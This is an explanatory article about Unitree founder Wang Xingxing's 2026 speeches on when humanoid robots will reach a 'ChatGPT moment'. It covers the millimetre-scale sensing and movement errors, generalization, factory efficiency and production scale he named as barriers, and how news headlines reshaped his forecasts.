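# Wang Xingxing on the barriers to commercial humanoid robots, October 2026

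## Wang Xingxing, Unitree and the October 2026 speeches

Wang Xingxing is the founder and chairman of Unitree Robotics, a company in Hangzhou, China, that makes robot dogs and humanoid robots. Humanoid robots are shaped roughly like people, though some makers also count models with arms and a torso on wheels. In October and November 2026, a few months after Unitree listed on the Shanghai stock exchange, Wang gave several speeches on how close humanoid robots are to doing useful work in factories and homes.

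Wang said in October that a "ChatGPT moment" for robots could be one to three years away. That autumn, he also said robots still need new training for each new setting and make mistakes in the last few millimetres of delicate jobs.

The phrase "ChatGPT moment" refers to the chatbot that OpenAI released in late 2022. China Daily's *Unitree chief says humanoid AI's 'ChatGPT moment' arriving in 1-2 yrs* (2026) traces it to an earlier phrase, "iPhone moment", which Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, first used in 2023 when he compared ChatGPT with the iPhone. For robots, it means the point at which they become visibly useful for general tasks. The comparison is loose. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) points out in *CEO of viral backflipping robot company says robots may be years from* that robots are too complex for it to carry over easily. Also, people could try ChatGPT in a browser, whereas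 somebody has to build and deliver every robot.

### From robot dogs to humanoids

Wang comes from Ningbo, on China's east coast. Campbell reported in *The Robots Cometh* (2026) that Wang became interested in robots at age ten, when he saw experiments on television by Marc Raibert, founder of the American robot maker Boston Dynamics. In 2009 he began a degree in mechatronics, which combines mechanical engineering with electronics, and in his first year he built a small two-legged robot from about 200 yuan (some $30) of parts.

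He also wrote a short course essay at university, arguing that neural networks would become more capable as they grew. He reasoned that people have bigger brains than chickens, dogs or pigs, and are cleverer. Wang told this story in Hangzhou in October 2026 while describing his long acquaintance with AI. The technology outlet 极客公园 recorded it in *宇树10周年，王兴兴：我劝你相信AI* (2026) and found his account sincere but selective, because it made a hardware engineer's career seem to have led directly to AI.

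For his master's degree, Wang built a four-legged robot called XDog. He then joined the drone maker DJI, left after two months, and founded Unitree in August 2016, aged 26. The company sold robot dogs first and sometimes struggled to meet its payroll in its early years. By the time it went public, it had shipped more than 33,000 robot dogs, close to 60% of the world market according to its prospectus.

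According to 极客公园, ChatGPT's success directly prompted Unitree to formally enter the humanoid business in 2023. In May 2024 the company released the G1, which is about 1.27 metres tall, weighs about 35 kilograms and went on sale at around $16,000. Wang said in Hangzhou that Unitree had produced 10,000 to 20,000 G1s, and he called it the world's best-selling humanoid model.

Most people in China know Unitree's robots as performers. Its humanoids danced alongside people in the 2025 Spring Festival Gala, state television's new-year show, and returned a year later to do backflips and leap over platforms. The hardware has kept improving since. In August 2026 Unitree showed a prototype nicknamed "Superman" that runs at 12.66 metres per second and jumps two metres from a standing start. The H2-X followed in October and runs for about eight hours on a charge, compared with about three for the earlier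 H2.

Wang said in an August speech that Unitree now puts more money and people into AI models than into anything else, the business newspaper Yicai reported in *宇树上市后首次演讲，王兴兴谈“让机器人自己写代码进化* (2026). The company tested one model in its own factory early in 2026. In July it released another, which handles several kinds of household and care tasks by itself.

Unitree listed on 19 August 2026 on the STAR Market, the Shanghai exchange's board for technology companies. It was the first humanoid maker on the A-share market, where mainland Chinese companies trade in yuan. It sold about 40 million shares at 150.8 yuan each. The shares closed the first day at 845 yuan, 460% above the offer price, according to Xinhua's *Unitree's STAR Market debut shines light on China's humanoid robot industry* (2026). Reported valuations differ because the price moved so much during the day. The shares opened at 1,100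 yuan, which is consistent with the $66 billion that Quiroz-Gutierrez gives. At the close the company was worth $50.68 billion, according to the figures in Liu and Zhang's *Unitree’s shares surge 460% on Shanghai market debut, validates China’s hard-tech path* (2026). The next day, the shares fell by about 19% and Wang told the World Robot Conference in Beijing that the breakthrough might still be as much as ten years off.

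### The speeches

Wang sounded different by 12 October, when he said at the opening ceremony of the China International Industry Fair in Shanghai that his biggest mistake of the past decade or so had been "not believing in AI enough". He was impressed by GPT-6, a new generation of OpenAI's general-purpose models, which Unitree was trying out on its robots. According to China Daily, he added that robots would have to become more adaptable and more efficient before factories could use them on a large scale.

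Ten days later, on 22 October, Unitree held its own event in Hangzhou, the 2026 World Physical AI Conference and the Unitree Partner Ecosystem Conference. Despite the two titles, this was a single event, and Wang gave one speech there. 邱 (2026) uses the full name in a report for the technology outlet 36Kr, *宇树王兴兴：物理AI会在未来两三年突破，非常害怕浪费每一天*, while 极客公园 uses only the first title.

Wang titled his 36-minute speech "Believe, believe in AI as much as possible" (相信，尽可能相信AI) and discussed his own products only at the beginning and end. The longest part was an appeal to take AI more seriously, in which he said that models had solved leading problems in mathematics and that AI reverse engineering had stripped software companies of their protection. He argued that even if models stopped improving now, they would already have transformed the world of information. He saw the next great opportunity in the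 physical world, and showed robots painting and placing Go stones under the control of an OpenAI model that nobody had trained for those tasks.

Unitree has a commercial interest in this message, as 极客公园 explains. If companies such as OpenAI and Google end up supplying the robot's brain, and that brain keeps getting better and cheaper, robot makers will compete on who can build reliable bodies at the lowest cost and in the largest numbers, which is what Unitree does best. That doesn't make Wang wrong about AI, but it is a reason to judge his evidence separately from his enthusiasm. The exhibition that day was also a reason for caution, because 极客公园 found that the most common uses on show were still guiding and entertaining visitors, with some security patrols by robot dogs.

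Wang made several more appearances in November. On the 4th, at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, he said that 2027 would very probably be a critical point for the industry. 胡 (2026) reported this remark in *宇树王兴兴：明年大概率是机器人行业的临界点*, along with Wang's admission that robots still do poorly at fine work such as taking phones apart or threading needles. On the 5th he spoke at the Hongqiao International Economic Forum, mostly about robots that fight each other. Later that month he told business leaders at the APEC CEO summit that robots' trouble with unfamiliar settings remained one of the biggest challenges.

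At the WISE2026 conference in Beijing on 26 November, Wang predicted that China could be making more robots than cars within five to ten years (胡, 2026, *王兴兴：5-10年内中国机器人产量有望超过汽车*). He also said that he saw no barrier in the foundations of physical AI that engineers could not overcome (新浪财经, 2026, *王兴兴：OpenAI并未放弃机器人而是技术收敛，物理AI底层*). Four days later, at the China Enterprise Forum, he returned to what was still unsolved, saying that a robot ought to be able to enter any home and start work but for now needs more training for each new setting (财联社, 2026, *王兴兴最新判断：家庭机器人是下一站*).

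### How a humanoid robot is controlled

A humanoid robot has two jobs, and separating them makes it easier to reconcile Wang's optimism with his list of problems. The first is motion control, which includes staying upright, walking, running and getting up after a fall. The second is deciding what to do and doing it with its hands.

For motion control, sensors measure the angle of each joint and the tilt of the body, and a program calculates many times a second how hard each motor should push. The G1 has between 23 and 43 motorised joints, depending on the version, so writing rules for all of them by hand is slow. Engineers now mostly use simulation training. They make a virtual copy of the robot that calculates gravity, friction and collisions, let it attempt a movement repeatedly, and reward the attempts that come closer to the goal. This trial-and-error method is called reinforcement learning.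 Falls in simulation do no damage, and thousands of copies can practise at once. When the virtual robot moves well, engineers load the same controller onto the real one. 邱 reports that Unitree has used the method since 2025 to build a general controller for the whole body, so that the company can teach new movements in batches.

A backflip suits this way of working. The engineers know the weight of every limb and the strength of every motor. The floor is flat and hard, and the robot touches nothing while in the air. The movement is the same each time and is easy to score by whether the robot lands on its feet.

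A robot can be excellent at backflips and still be very bad at folding shirts, because the strength and balance that a backflip mainly requires hardly help with folding. The shirt lies in a different heap each time, so the robot must first find the collar and sleeves with its cameras. Cloth bends and slips as soon as the fingers pull on it, and simulators reproduce this only roughly. One layer of fabric differs from two by only about a millimetre, and the hand often blocks the camera's view of how many the fingers have caught. If the first fold is crooked, the second will be worse.

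Wang doesn't think the gymnastics are wasted. On a panel in Hangzhou with the former basketball player Yao Ming, he addressed a question his company often gets, which is why its robots always perform and never work. He compared their boxing and ball games to human exercise, which builds stability and precision for later tasks, and added that nobody could expect work from a robot that cannot walk properly. Fighting is also a good test of reliability because it exposes the robot to collisions and falls. These arguments are reasonable, but they only show that good motion control is necessary for work.

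Global Times' *Unitree founder explains why robot fighting is less entertaining than before* (2026) reports Wang's claim at the Hongqiao forum that two Unitree robots can now fight without a human operator and stay upright under heavy blows. The robots use live camera images to choose among a dozen to about 20 actions, fewer than household work requires. Wang said that adding more would take training.

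Embodied AI is AI that senses and acts through a physical body. Physical AI is a broader term that also covers cars and industrial systems, though Wang uses it mostly for robots. Two kinds of model come up often in this field. A vision-language-action model, or VLA, turns camera images and a spoken or written instruction directly into robot movements. Given a picture of a table and the words "put the cup in the sink", it produces the motions of the arm and hand, with no separate program for each step. A world model predicts how the surroundings will change, in particular in response to the robot's actions, such as whether a cup will slide or tip over when the gripper pushes it from one side. A robot with a good world model can compare likely outcomes before it moves. Unitree released a model in May 2026 that combines the two approaches. The company had tried world models some years earlier,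 set them aside after disappointing results, and returned to them in 2025.

Such models make a robot more adaptable but its movements less polished. In August Wang demonstrated a system that generates movements from voice commands. 杨 (2026) reports in *王兴兴：机器人的进化速度正在大幅提升，未来可能超出预估* that the robot hesitates while the model computes, carries out the same command slightly differently each time, and moves less smoothly than it would under a script, but copes better when something disturbs it. Unitree had begun testing the system by having the robot tidy a cluttered meeting room, which it could do, but slowly.

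Wang says the biggest bottleneck in the field is generalization, a robot's ability to succeed with objects, places and tasks it was not trained on. According to 通信世界's *王兴兴：机器人技术已近临界点，泛化能力成关键* (2026), this means a working robot can cope with changes in lighting, objects, room layout or the order of work without another round of training. In his August speech, Wang said that after enough data collection and training, a model can succeed almost 100% of the time in one fixed setting, but its success rate drops badly if the object or surroundings change even a little.

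## The barriers Wang named between a working robot and a product

Wang said in October that robots struggle in unfamiliar settings mainly because AI models and robot bodies don't yet work together well enough. He told an audience in Hangzhou on 22 October that models could largely plan the steps of a job and guide a robot to the right place, but that the robot often failed once it had to handle something. He named other barriers that month, including the low efficiency of robots in factories and the small number of robots the industry makes.

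Journalists quoted the Hangzhou speech only briefly and paraphrased much more of it, so it isn't always clear which words are Wang's. On planning and navigation, for example, 极客公园 quotes him as saying that the problem is "in a sense" already solved, while 东方财富网's *宇树王兴兴：已看到物理AI被击穿的苗头 最快1到2年后发生* (2026) quotes him as saying only that it is solved fairly well.

### Input-output alignment

Wang said in Hangzhou that the core challenge for embodied AI is aligning the inputs and outputs of AI models with real robots (证券时报, *宇树科技王兴兴：AI模型的输入输出和真实机器人的对齐是具身智能迈过ChatGPT时刻最核心挑战*, 2026). He means that the model's picture of the world should match the real one, and that the robot's movements should match the model's output. This differs from the usual meaning of "alignment" in AI, which is making a system's goals match what people want. 东方财富网 quoted him as calling this the only problem that nobody had fully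 solved, and the toughest one in physical AI.

千龙网's *宇树科技王兴兴：行业竞争惨烈，害怕浪费每一天* (2026) describes both halves of the problem most clearly: sensor measurements differ from the true state of the world, and the robot's actual motion differs from the command.

Suppose a robot is reaching for a cup, and its camera places the cup 3 mm too far to the left, perhaps because the glaze reflects light or because somebody knocked the camera last week. The model then plans a good reach to the wrong point. The arm adds its own errors because the gears have a little slack, the arm bends under its own weight, and the body sways as the arm stretches out. Errors at the shoulder also grow along the arm. If the shoulder joint is off by half a degree, a hand 60 cm away ends up about 5 mm from its planned position.

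Language models don't have this difficulty. 中华网's *王兴兴：全世界对AI信仰还不够 呼吁加大AI信任与投入* (2026) paraphrases Wang as saying that they work in a purely digital space, where inputs and outputs are vectors (lists of numbers) and the conversion is reversible and almost without loss. When somebody types "cup", the software turns the word into numbers and can turn them back into exactly the same word. The answer also reaches the screen unchanged. The model may still misunderstand the question or get the answer wrong, but the conversion doesn't distort the words. When a model controls a robot, both its input and its output are distorted, and general knowledge about cups can't correct for a camera that is 3 mm off.

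The contrast between chatbots and robots is somewhat weaker for inputs than for outputs, because a chatbot that reads a blurry photograph also works from a poor measurement. A chatbot's text appears on the screen as generated, and a user who dislikes it can ask for another answer. A robot that misses a cup may knock it over, so its next attempt starts from a different and usually worse position.

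### The last few centimetres

Wang's best-known name for the result is the "last few centimetres" problem. He used the phrase at the World Robot Conference on 20 August, according to 网易智能's *王兴兴谈具身智能"ChatGPT时刻* (2026). At a digital trade fair in Hangzhou on 24 September, he spoke of errors of a few millimetres and said that whoever solved them would have solved robots completely, according to 每经网's *宇树科技王兴兴：机器人核心瓶颈是能否解决几毫米的工作误差* (2026).

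At the Hongqiao forum on 5 November, Wang said that a robot may recognise its target and plan the right movement but still fail at gripping or assembly because of an error in the last few centimetres or even millimetres. 凤凰网科技's *王兴兴谈物理AI最大瓶颈，称未来1至2年或可解决* (2026) lists the same two sources of error he had named in his October speech, the sensors and the movement.

Errors of this size matter only when the hand makes contact with something. If the fingers are 5 mm too far to one side, one touches the cup before the other and pushes it away. If the hand is 5 mm too low, a stiff arm presses hard against the table. According to 邱, Wang said in Hangzhou that picking up an object was relatively easy and that assembling precise parts was much harder. Fingers that open wide and close around a block will centre it even if they start slightly off, but a plug that is 2 mm off won't go into its socket.

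An invented example shows how much a few millimetres can cost. Suppose that a robot has to push a pin into a hole and succeeds only if the pin comes down within 2 mm of the centre. Its sensing errors have a standard deviation of 3 mm, which means that about two-thirds of its measurements fall within 3 mm of the truth. Its movement errors have a standard deviation of 4 mm. If the two kinds of error are independent, they add up on some attempts and partly cancel on others, so the combined figure is less than 7 mm. To find it, one adds the squares and takes the root:

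√(3² + 4²) = √25 = 5 mm

If the errors follow a bell curve centered on the target, the pin lands within 2 mm of it left to right only about 31% of the time. The pin also has to line up front to back. If the errors in the two directions are independent and equally large, the robot gets both right on about one attempt in ten.

Perfecting only the camera or only the arm is not enough. With a perfect camera and the same arm, the 4 mm of movement error remains, and success along one axis rises only from 31% to 38%. With a perfect arm and the same camera, it rises to about 50%. To land within 2 mm on 99% of attempts, the combined error would have to fall from 5 mm to about 0.8 mm, so both the camera and the arm would need to improve a great deal. This supports Wang's decision to treat inputs and outputs as a single problem.

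The same 5 mm error would hardly matter in a game of Go. The lines on a full-size board are about 22 mm apart at their closest, so a stone can land up to 11 mm off and still be nearest to the right crossing. The imaginary robot would stay within that margin along one axis about 97% of the time. Wang's demonstration of a robot placing Go stones under GPT-6's control is therefore better evidence that the model can plan than that a robot can assemble a phone.

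### Correcting errors during contact

People aren't especially precise either. Someone unlocking a door in the dark usually misses the keyhole at first, feels the key scrape the metal, and slides it sideways until it drops in. They succeed by noticing and correcting the error, and a robot can do the same.

Engineers call this closed-loop control, or feedback. The robot lowers the pin until it touches something. A force sensor in the wrist measures how hard the pin is pressing and from which side, and a program uses this to estimate which way the hole lies. The hand moves a little in that direction and the sensor measures again, many times a second, until the pin goes in. The arm also has to give way slightly when it meets resistance, or the first touch could bend the pin.

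In the pin example, suppose touching the rim cuts the combined error from 5 mm to 1 mm. With the same camera and arm, the robot then lands within 2 mm along one axis about 95% of the time, up from 31%. Feedback can therefore make up for quite poor hardware, as long as the robot interprets the touch signals correctly and reacts in time.

*王兴兴：最快明年机器人就能整理房间 物理交互仍需提升* (新浪财经, 2026) paraphrases Wang as saying in Hangzhou that today's large models were poor at correcting errors once the robot was in contact with an object. 邱 describes the weakness as failing to sense changes in the surroundings and correct mistakes quickly enough. At the end of November, Wang said again that the errors at both ends need "dynamic correction", a phrase 张 (2026) quotes directly in *王兴兴：未来几年，机器人在家庭场景的落地空间和发展速度，可能会超过其他行业*.

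Coverage of the speech doesn't include a detailed explanation from Wang of why the models are weak at this, but two likely causes are slow responses and too little training data about touch. A cup that slips from a robot's fingers falls about 5 centimetres in the first tenth of a second, so a model that needs a full second to respond is far too late. The text, pictures and video that models learn from show how objects look and what people do with them, but contain very little about how hard somebody pressed or what their fingers felt when a screw began to slip.

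Engineers can get around the first difficulty by having a small controller react to forces hundreds of times a second while the large model chooses the next step. This works well if the engineers know what the robot will touch. But a controller tuned for a metal pin may crush a paper cup, so a person or another system has to set how gently the robot grips an object it has never held.

Practice on real robots is also expensive. 董, in *机器人“ChatGPT时刻”最快两年*, reports a July 2026 speech in which Yao Maoqing, a partner at the rival robot maker AgiBot, named this as one of three barriers in the field. Yao said that feedback also comes slowly and that a single failure may destroy parts or even the whole machine. He was talking about learning over many attempts, whereas Wang was talking about correction within a single attempt. But a robot that rarely practises recovering from mistakes will have little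 experience to draw on when it makes one.

胡 (2026) reports in *王兴兴十天两次谈“尽可能相信AI”，宇树加速补具身“大脑”* that Wang described much of the trouble with real objects as an engineering problem, which fits his view that it will be solved fairly soon. But engineering problems can take a long time, particularly when a product has to work nearly every time.

A second invented example shows why. A job has ten contact steps, such as picking up a part, turning it, fitting it and fastening it, then doing much the same with other parts, and the robot has to get every step right. If each step succeeds 95% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that all ten succeed is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%.

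| Success at each step | Success at all ten steps |
|---|---|
| 95% | about 60% |
| 99% | about 90% |
| 99.9% | about 99% |

A robot that gets each step right 95% of the time looks very good in a short video, but it would fail about 40% of ten-step jobs. Even at 99.9% per step, a robot that did one such job a minute would fail about five times in an eight-hour shift.

Recovering from failures improves these figures a lot. Suppose the 95% robot always notices when a step has failed and can try once more, with the same chance of success. A step now fails only if both attempts fail, so each step succeeds 99.75% of the time and the whole job about 97.5%. This assumes the first failure did no damage, which is often untrue. For example, a robot that has dropped the part under the bench can't simply repeat the step.

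### New objects and new rooms

Wang treats generalization as closely tied to alignment. In Hangzhou, his example of the alignment problem was a robot whose success rate drops when it has to grasp an object it has never seen. 中华网's account of the speech repeats his August point that near-perfect success in one trained setting doesn't carry over to a new one. At Hongqiao he placed alignment first, saying that errors in sensing and movement then weaken generalization.

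This seems odd at first because the robot has the same camera and arm in both settings. If their errors caused the failures, it should also fail in the familiar room.

Training probably hides many of the errors, because some are the same every time. If an arm always sags by 4 mm when it lifts a certain box, the model can learn from its attempts to aim 4 mm higher, without anybody measuring the sag. It can also learn to correct for a camera that, under certain lamps, always places the box slightly too far away. But these corrections only suit the box and room the robot learned them with. If a heavier box makes the arm sag by 7 mm, or different lamps change the camera's error, the old corrections are wrong, even though the robot is no less accurate than before.

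If this is right, near-perfect success in a trained setting shows that today's arms and cameras are good enough for at least some jobs. It would also explain why Wang emphasizes correction during the task, since a robot that can feel and fix an unfamiliar error doesn't need to have learned that error in advance.

But alignment probably doesn't account for all of the drop. A robot in an unfamiliar kitchen may also fail because it doesn't know that a lid unscrews, or because it mistakes a sponge for cake. Wang thinks general AI models already handle most of this kind of understanding.

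Others put more blame on a shortage of data. According to 董's report, Yao's first barrier was that recordings of real physical interaction are scarce and expensive to collect. He estimated that the robot industry may have at least 10,000 times less data than the leading language models train on, and that robots may need around 100 million hours of it before they can do common tasks in a new place on request. His remaining barrier was the lack of a shared way to represent the physical world across tasks, places and robots, which limits how useful one robot's data is to another.

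Wang has made a similar point himself. He told the Hangzhou audience that people had scolded him for mentioning the limits of vision-language-action models in a speech in August 2025. According to 千龙网, he argued then that the data for such models was neither good enough nor plentiful enough for dealing with the real world. So he and Yao differ mainly in emphasis. If Wang is right that general models now supply most of the understanding, robots mostly need better correction at the moment of contact, which might come quickly. The wait will probably be longer if robots first need 100 million hours of practice, because somebody has to collect those hours.

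### Efficiency in factories

In his Shanghai speech on 12 October, Wang added efficiency to the list. He said Unitree and other companies were already running pilots in factories, and that both generalization and efficiency had to improve before factories could use the robots on a large scale. 21世纪经济报道's *王兴兴说最大的错误就是对AI不够相信* (2026) quotes the passage, in which he also said solutions would very probably come in the next few years. He gave no figures for how slow the robots are.

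Factory efficiency depends largely on cycle time, the time a robot or worker takes to do a job once. If a robot takes twice as long as a person, it produces half as much per hour and, on an assembly line, holds up everyone after it. It can make up some of the difference by working at night, but only if it can run unattended.

The easiest way to improve a robot's success rate is often to slow it down, because its arm sways less and it has more time to adjust by touch. Suppose the robot takes 30 seconds to do the ten-step job and gets each step right 95% of the time. In an hour it attempts 120 jobs, completes about 72 and spoils about 48. If it works at half the speed and gets each step right 99% of the time, it attempts only 60 jobs, completes about 54 and spoils about six.

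The slower robot makes fewer good parts, but most factories would prefer it because each failure may waste material or require a worker to step in. Neither version would be attractive compared with a person who finishes 100 jobs an hour and almost never spoils one. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a robot that can do a job may still not be worth buying.

Preparing a robot for each job also takes work. 千龙网 reports that an employee of one company in Unitree's start-up programme said Unitree had lent the company a robot for free and asked it in return to develop movements for sorting parcels, loading machines and spraying. The employee compared these tasks to exam questions. Better generalization would reduce this work, because the same model could move between jobs with little extra preparation.

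### Ten million robots a year

In Hangzhou, Wang also listed what he thought would matter most for the industry in future. He put the ability to mass-produce robot hardware first, followed by physical AI models, then very large computing centres and the manufacture of processors and memory chips, according to 新浪财经's *宇树王兴兴：机器人行业竞争很惨烈，物理AI迎来突破* (2026). He added that data, computing power, chip capacity, energy and minerals would be the key resources.

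Unitree makes tens of thousands of robots and several hundred thousand joint motors a year. 极客公园 reports that Wang called this "completely not enough" and said robots would become truly widespread only when production reached at least ten million a year. 邱 clarifies that Wang meant the whole industry's capacity, so the figure isn't a sales target for Unitree.

If Unitree makes 50,000 robots a year, Wang's figure of ten million is 200 times as many. *王兴兴谈“盈利不是唯一指标”：想投入去做推动人类发展的科技* (胡, 2026) cites official figures that put China's output of humanoids at more than 40,000 in the first half of 2026 and suggest that it will pass 100,000 for the full year, about a hundredth of Wang's figure. The simplest version of the G1 has 23 motorised joints, so making ten million robots like it each year would take 230 million joint motors.

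Wang thinks the industry can close the gap. In late November he predicted that China could make more robots than cars within five to ten years, with robot output above 20 million a year. He argued that the same factory can turn out more robots than cars because robots are smaller and take somewhat less engineering work once production is running well, according to 凤凰网科技's *宇树王兴兴：5到10年内中国机器人年产量有望超过汽车* (2026). Starting from 100,000 humanoids in 2026, reaching 20 million in ten years would take growth of about 70% a year, and reaching it in five would mean almost tripling output every year. Wang was speaking of robots in general, so the real starting point is somewhat higher. But China made more than 30 million cars in 2025, so 20 million robots would not be enough to overtake them.

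A young industry can grow at these rates. IDC, a market research firm, counted almost 25,000 humanoid shipments worldwide in the first half of 2026, more than five times as many as a year earlier, according to 凤凰网科技. That is well below the official count of Chinese production alone. Any calculation based on these counts is rough, because one measures shipments and the other production, and the two counts may also use different definitions of a humanoid.

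At the APEC summit in November, Wang said that a jump in demand to millions or tens of millions of robots would test manufacturing, reliability and after-sales service, according to 凤凰网科技's *机器人进家门就能干活？王兴兴称还差关键一步* (2026). If ten million robots each broke down once a year, the companies would face more than 27,000 repairs a day. A family or a small shop can't put up with a robot that needs an engineer every few weeks, as a research laboratory can.

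Unlike the other barriers, this one would remain even with better AI. Wang said on 30 November that once the last few millimetres were solved, robots would have almost no technical bottleneck left, but that production, reliability, service and other engineering work would still take time. He was also admitting that even his own company is far smaller than he thinks necessary.

### Services before factories and homes

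Wang expected commercial services to adopt robots first. In Shanghai he said they might move faster than industry, and in Hangzhou he said they would move faster than both homes and industry. 21世纪经济报道 gives no reason for the first remark, and 科创板日报's *王兴兴：物理AI已看到被击穿的迹象* (2026) gives none for the second.

His other arguments suggest one. Commercial services include work in hotels, shops, museums and exhibition halls, where much of a robot's job is greeting people, answering questions and showing them the way. This work requires speech, navigation and steady walking, all of which Wang considers largely solved, and it involves hardly any contact with objects. It also matters little if a guide robot takes ten seconds longer to cross a lobby. A factory robot has to compete on speed with people and specialised machines, and a household robot meets different furniture, clothes and clutter in every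 home.

This reasoning applies to only part of the service sector. Making hotel beds and filling shop shelves pose the same difficulty in the last few centimetres as assembly does. Service businesses may well buy the most robots at first, but mainly for the jobs that need the least dexterity.

Wang had changed his emphasis by 30 November, when he told the China Enterprise Forum that homes might offer robots more room and develop faster than other sectors over the next few years, according to 张. He may have meant the size of the market rather than who buys first, so this doesn't strictly contradict his earlier statement. But homes are also where robots meet the most unfamiliar objects, and he said in the same speech that the last few millimetres remained unsolved.

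## What Wang forecast, and how his dates moved

The claim that humanoid robots will have their breakthrough "by 2027" goes back to an answer Wang gave at the Shanghai fair on 12 October 2026. 科创板日报 quotes him as saying that the tipping point could come fairly soon, "if it goes fast, possibly even within one or two years". He reasoned that OpenAI's GPT-7 would come out in 2027 and might solve embodied AI outright. One or two years from that day is October 2027 or October 2028, so 2027 was the early end of the range he gave for fast progress.

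Wang has answered the same question many times, and his answers differ by years. The table lists the main ones since August 2025. The last column counts forward from the day he spoke.

| When and where | What he forecast | Dates this implies |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025, World Robot Conference, Beijing | One to five years (reports differ) | 2026 to 2030 |
| 5 November 2025, Hongqiao forum, Shanghai | A hope for "next year or the year after" | 2026 or 2027 |
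| December 2025, television interview | One to two years | Late 2026 to late 2027 |
| 22 July 2026, internet forum, Xi'an | Two to three years at the earliest | Mid-2028 to mid-2029 at the earliest |
| 20 August 2026, World Robot Conference, Beijing | Two to three years if fast, five or even ten if slow | 2028 to 2029, or 2031 to 2036 |
| 12 October 2026, industry fair, Shanghai | Perhaps within one or two years, because GPT-7 might solve the problem in 2027 | By October 2027 or October 2028 |
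| 22 October 2026, speech in Hangzhou | One to two years, or two to three | October 2027 to October 2029 |
| 22 October 2026, television interview in Hangzhou | Next year if fast, the year after if slow, about five years at the latest | 2027, 2028 or about 2031 |
| 4 November 2026, World Internet Conference, Wuzhen | 2027 very probably a critical point for the industry | 2027 |
| 5 November 2026, Hongqiao forum, Shanghai | The alignment problem may be solved in one to two years | Late 2027 to late 2028 |

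Over these fifteen months, Wang moved his earliest date from 2026 to 2028 and then to 2027. China Daily described the October forecast as faster than previously thought, which is true compared with his July and August forecasts. But Wang had already told the state broadcaster CCTV in December 2025 that the moment could come within one to two years, according to 纯钧 (2025), in *宇树科技CEO王兴兴:具身智能“ChatGPT时刻”或在未来一两年到来*. Ten months later he gave nearly the same range, so the expected date was now about ten months later.

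Wang's original forecast is uncertain because reporters at the August 2025 conference gave different numbers. Liu and Qiao (2025) titled their article *Robotics Industry's 'ChatGPT Moment' Could Arrive in One to Five Years*. The headline of zhangxinyue (2025) is *Unitree CEO Says Humanoid Robots 'ChatGPT Moment' Could Arrive in 3–5 Years*, but the summary under it gives one to three years. tech360.tv (2025) used the title *China’s Unitree Predicts Robotics’ ‘ChatGPT Moment’ Within Two Years*, and Quiroz-Gutierrez, looking back a year later, wrote "within five years at the latest". These would roughly fit a forecast of one to three years if things went well and three to five if they didn't, though none of the four puts it that way. The one-year end of the range passed in August 2026. By then Wang was back at the same conference, saying the "ChatGPT moment" would take two to three more years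 even if things went fast.

In November 2025, Wang hoped that his company or any laboratory in the world would achieve a goal narrower than a product in 2026 or 2027, according to 陈子帅 and colleagues (2025), in *王兴兴:我们一直在推进让机器人“真的干活”*. He also said that robot models were progressing a little more slowly than people had imagined, and that success in AI still depended partly on luck.

Yicai reported the more cautious July forecast from Xi'an. The August forecast was more cautious still, at least at the slow end. However, 高雅丽 (2026) reported in *王兴兴：具身智能“ChatGPT时刻”最快两三年到来* that Wang closed his August speech by saying development would go somewhat faster than he had estimated. Two weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which the company's president called a "generational leap", according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026). Wang credited GPT-6 when he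 shortened his forecast in October.

Wang made his firmest statement in Wuzhen on 4 November, as 胡 reported. "Very probably" is more confident than the October ranges, in which 2027 was only the fast case. But a critical point for an industry is a vague prediction, and the next day Wang went back to a range. 凤凰网科技 reports that he gave one to two years for solving the alignment problem, the mismatch between AI models and real robots. He had called this the biggest obstacle to the ChatGPT moment, so the two forecasts are consistent, but solving it would not by itself put a capable robot in anyone's home.

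### How the range became a date

The day after the Shanghai fair, the technology site TechRadar ran the headline *Unitree CEO says robotics breakthrough could happen in 2027*, which gave many English readers the year 2027. The article quotes Wang as saying "within one or two years". The headline is consistent with that because it says "could", but it leaves out 2028.

Coverage of the television interview on 22 October dropped more of Wang's qualifications than coverage of his speech that morning. CCTV's own headline, in *王兴兴接受央视采访* (2026), put the ChatGPT moment next year "at the earliest", which matches his answer. Yicai's headline that evening said that Wang predicted a turning point for physical AI next year, and left the year after, and the outer limit of about five years, to the second paragraph. 东方财富网's headline on the speech gave one to two years at the soonest, though the article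 opens by saying that the breakthrough might come as early as next year.

Editors had the same freedom in August, when the forecast ranged from two years to ten. Quiroz-Gutierrez's headline said robots could be years from their ChatGPT moment, while The Jerusalem Post headlined its report on the same speech *Unitree CEO predicts AI breakthrough for humanoid robots*. The Next Web's headline, *Unitree’s founder says robots are nearing a ‘ChatGPT moment’*, was also optimistic, but the article's opening lines said that Wang spent part of the same appearance explaining why the moment might be a decade away.

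### The 80% test

In his August 2026 speech, transcribed by 网易智能, Wang said that the test for the ChatGPT moment is whether a robot can complete about 80% of tasks in 80% of unfamiliar places, given only a spoken or written instruction. He had described this "double 80%" test to CCTV in December 2025, adding that there was no need to insist on 100%, according to 纯钧.

Wang's earlier test was easier because it involved a single errand. In August 2025, Liu and Qiao report, the robot had to hand a bottle of water to a particular person sitting in a large group, somewhere it had never been. By November, Wang was asking for the robot to complete about 80% of tasks, a version of the test that City News Service's *Unitree Founder Defines 'ChatGPT Moment' for Embodied Intelligence* (2025) gives in English. His examples, though, were still fetching water and carrying something to a reporter.

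Reports of the August 2026 speech differ on whether Wang's test has one 80% threshold or two. 高雅丽 and Quiroz-Gutierrez both give the version with one, in which the robot manages about 80% of tasks in any unfamiliar place, such as a home. Wang gave both versions in the speech, a few sentences apart.

The difference matters. Suppose a robot only just meets both figures and fails at everything in the remaining fifth of places. Across all places it completes

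0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64

or 64% of tasks. The version with one figure requires 80% everywhere. If the robot still managed half the tasks in the difficult places, its overall figure would be 0.64 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 74%.

A family that asked the robot for ten things a day would see about two failures, even in a home where it worked well. One family in five might own a robot that hardly worked at all. A robot with this success rate could still be extraordinary by today's standards, and ChatGPT also made many mistakes in 2022.

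The phrase "80% of tasks" is ambiguous. It could mean that the robot reliably does eight chores out of ten and can't do the other two, in which case the family soon learns what to ask for. Or it could mean that the robot fails at every chore one time in five, so somebody has to keep watching it. In November 2025 Wang spoke of 80% of tasks and of an 80% success rate in the same answer. An 80% success rate is demanding for long chores, because a robot that finishes a ten-step job 80% of the time, with no second attempts, has to get each step right about 98% of the time.

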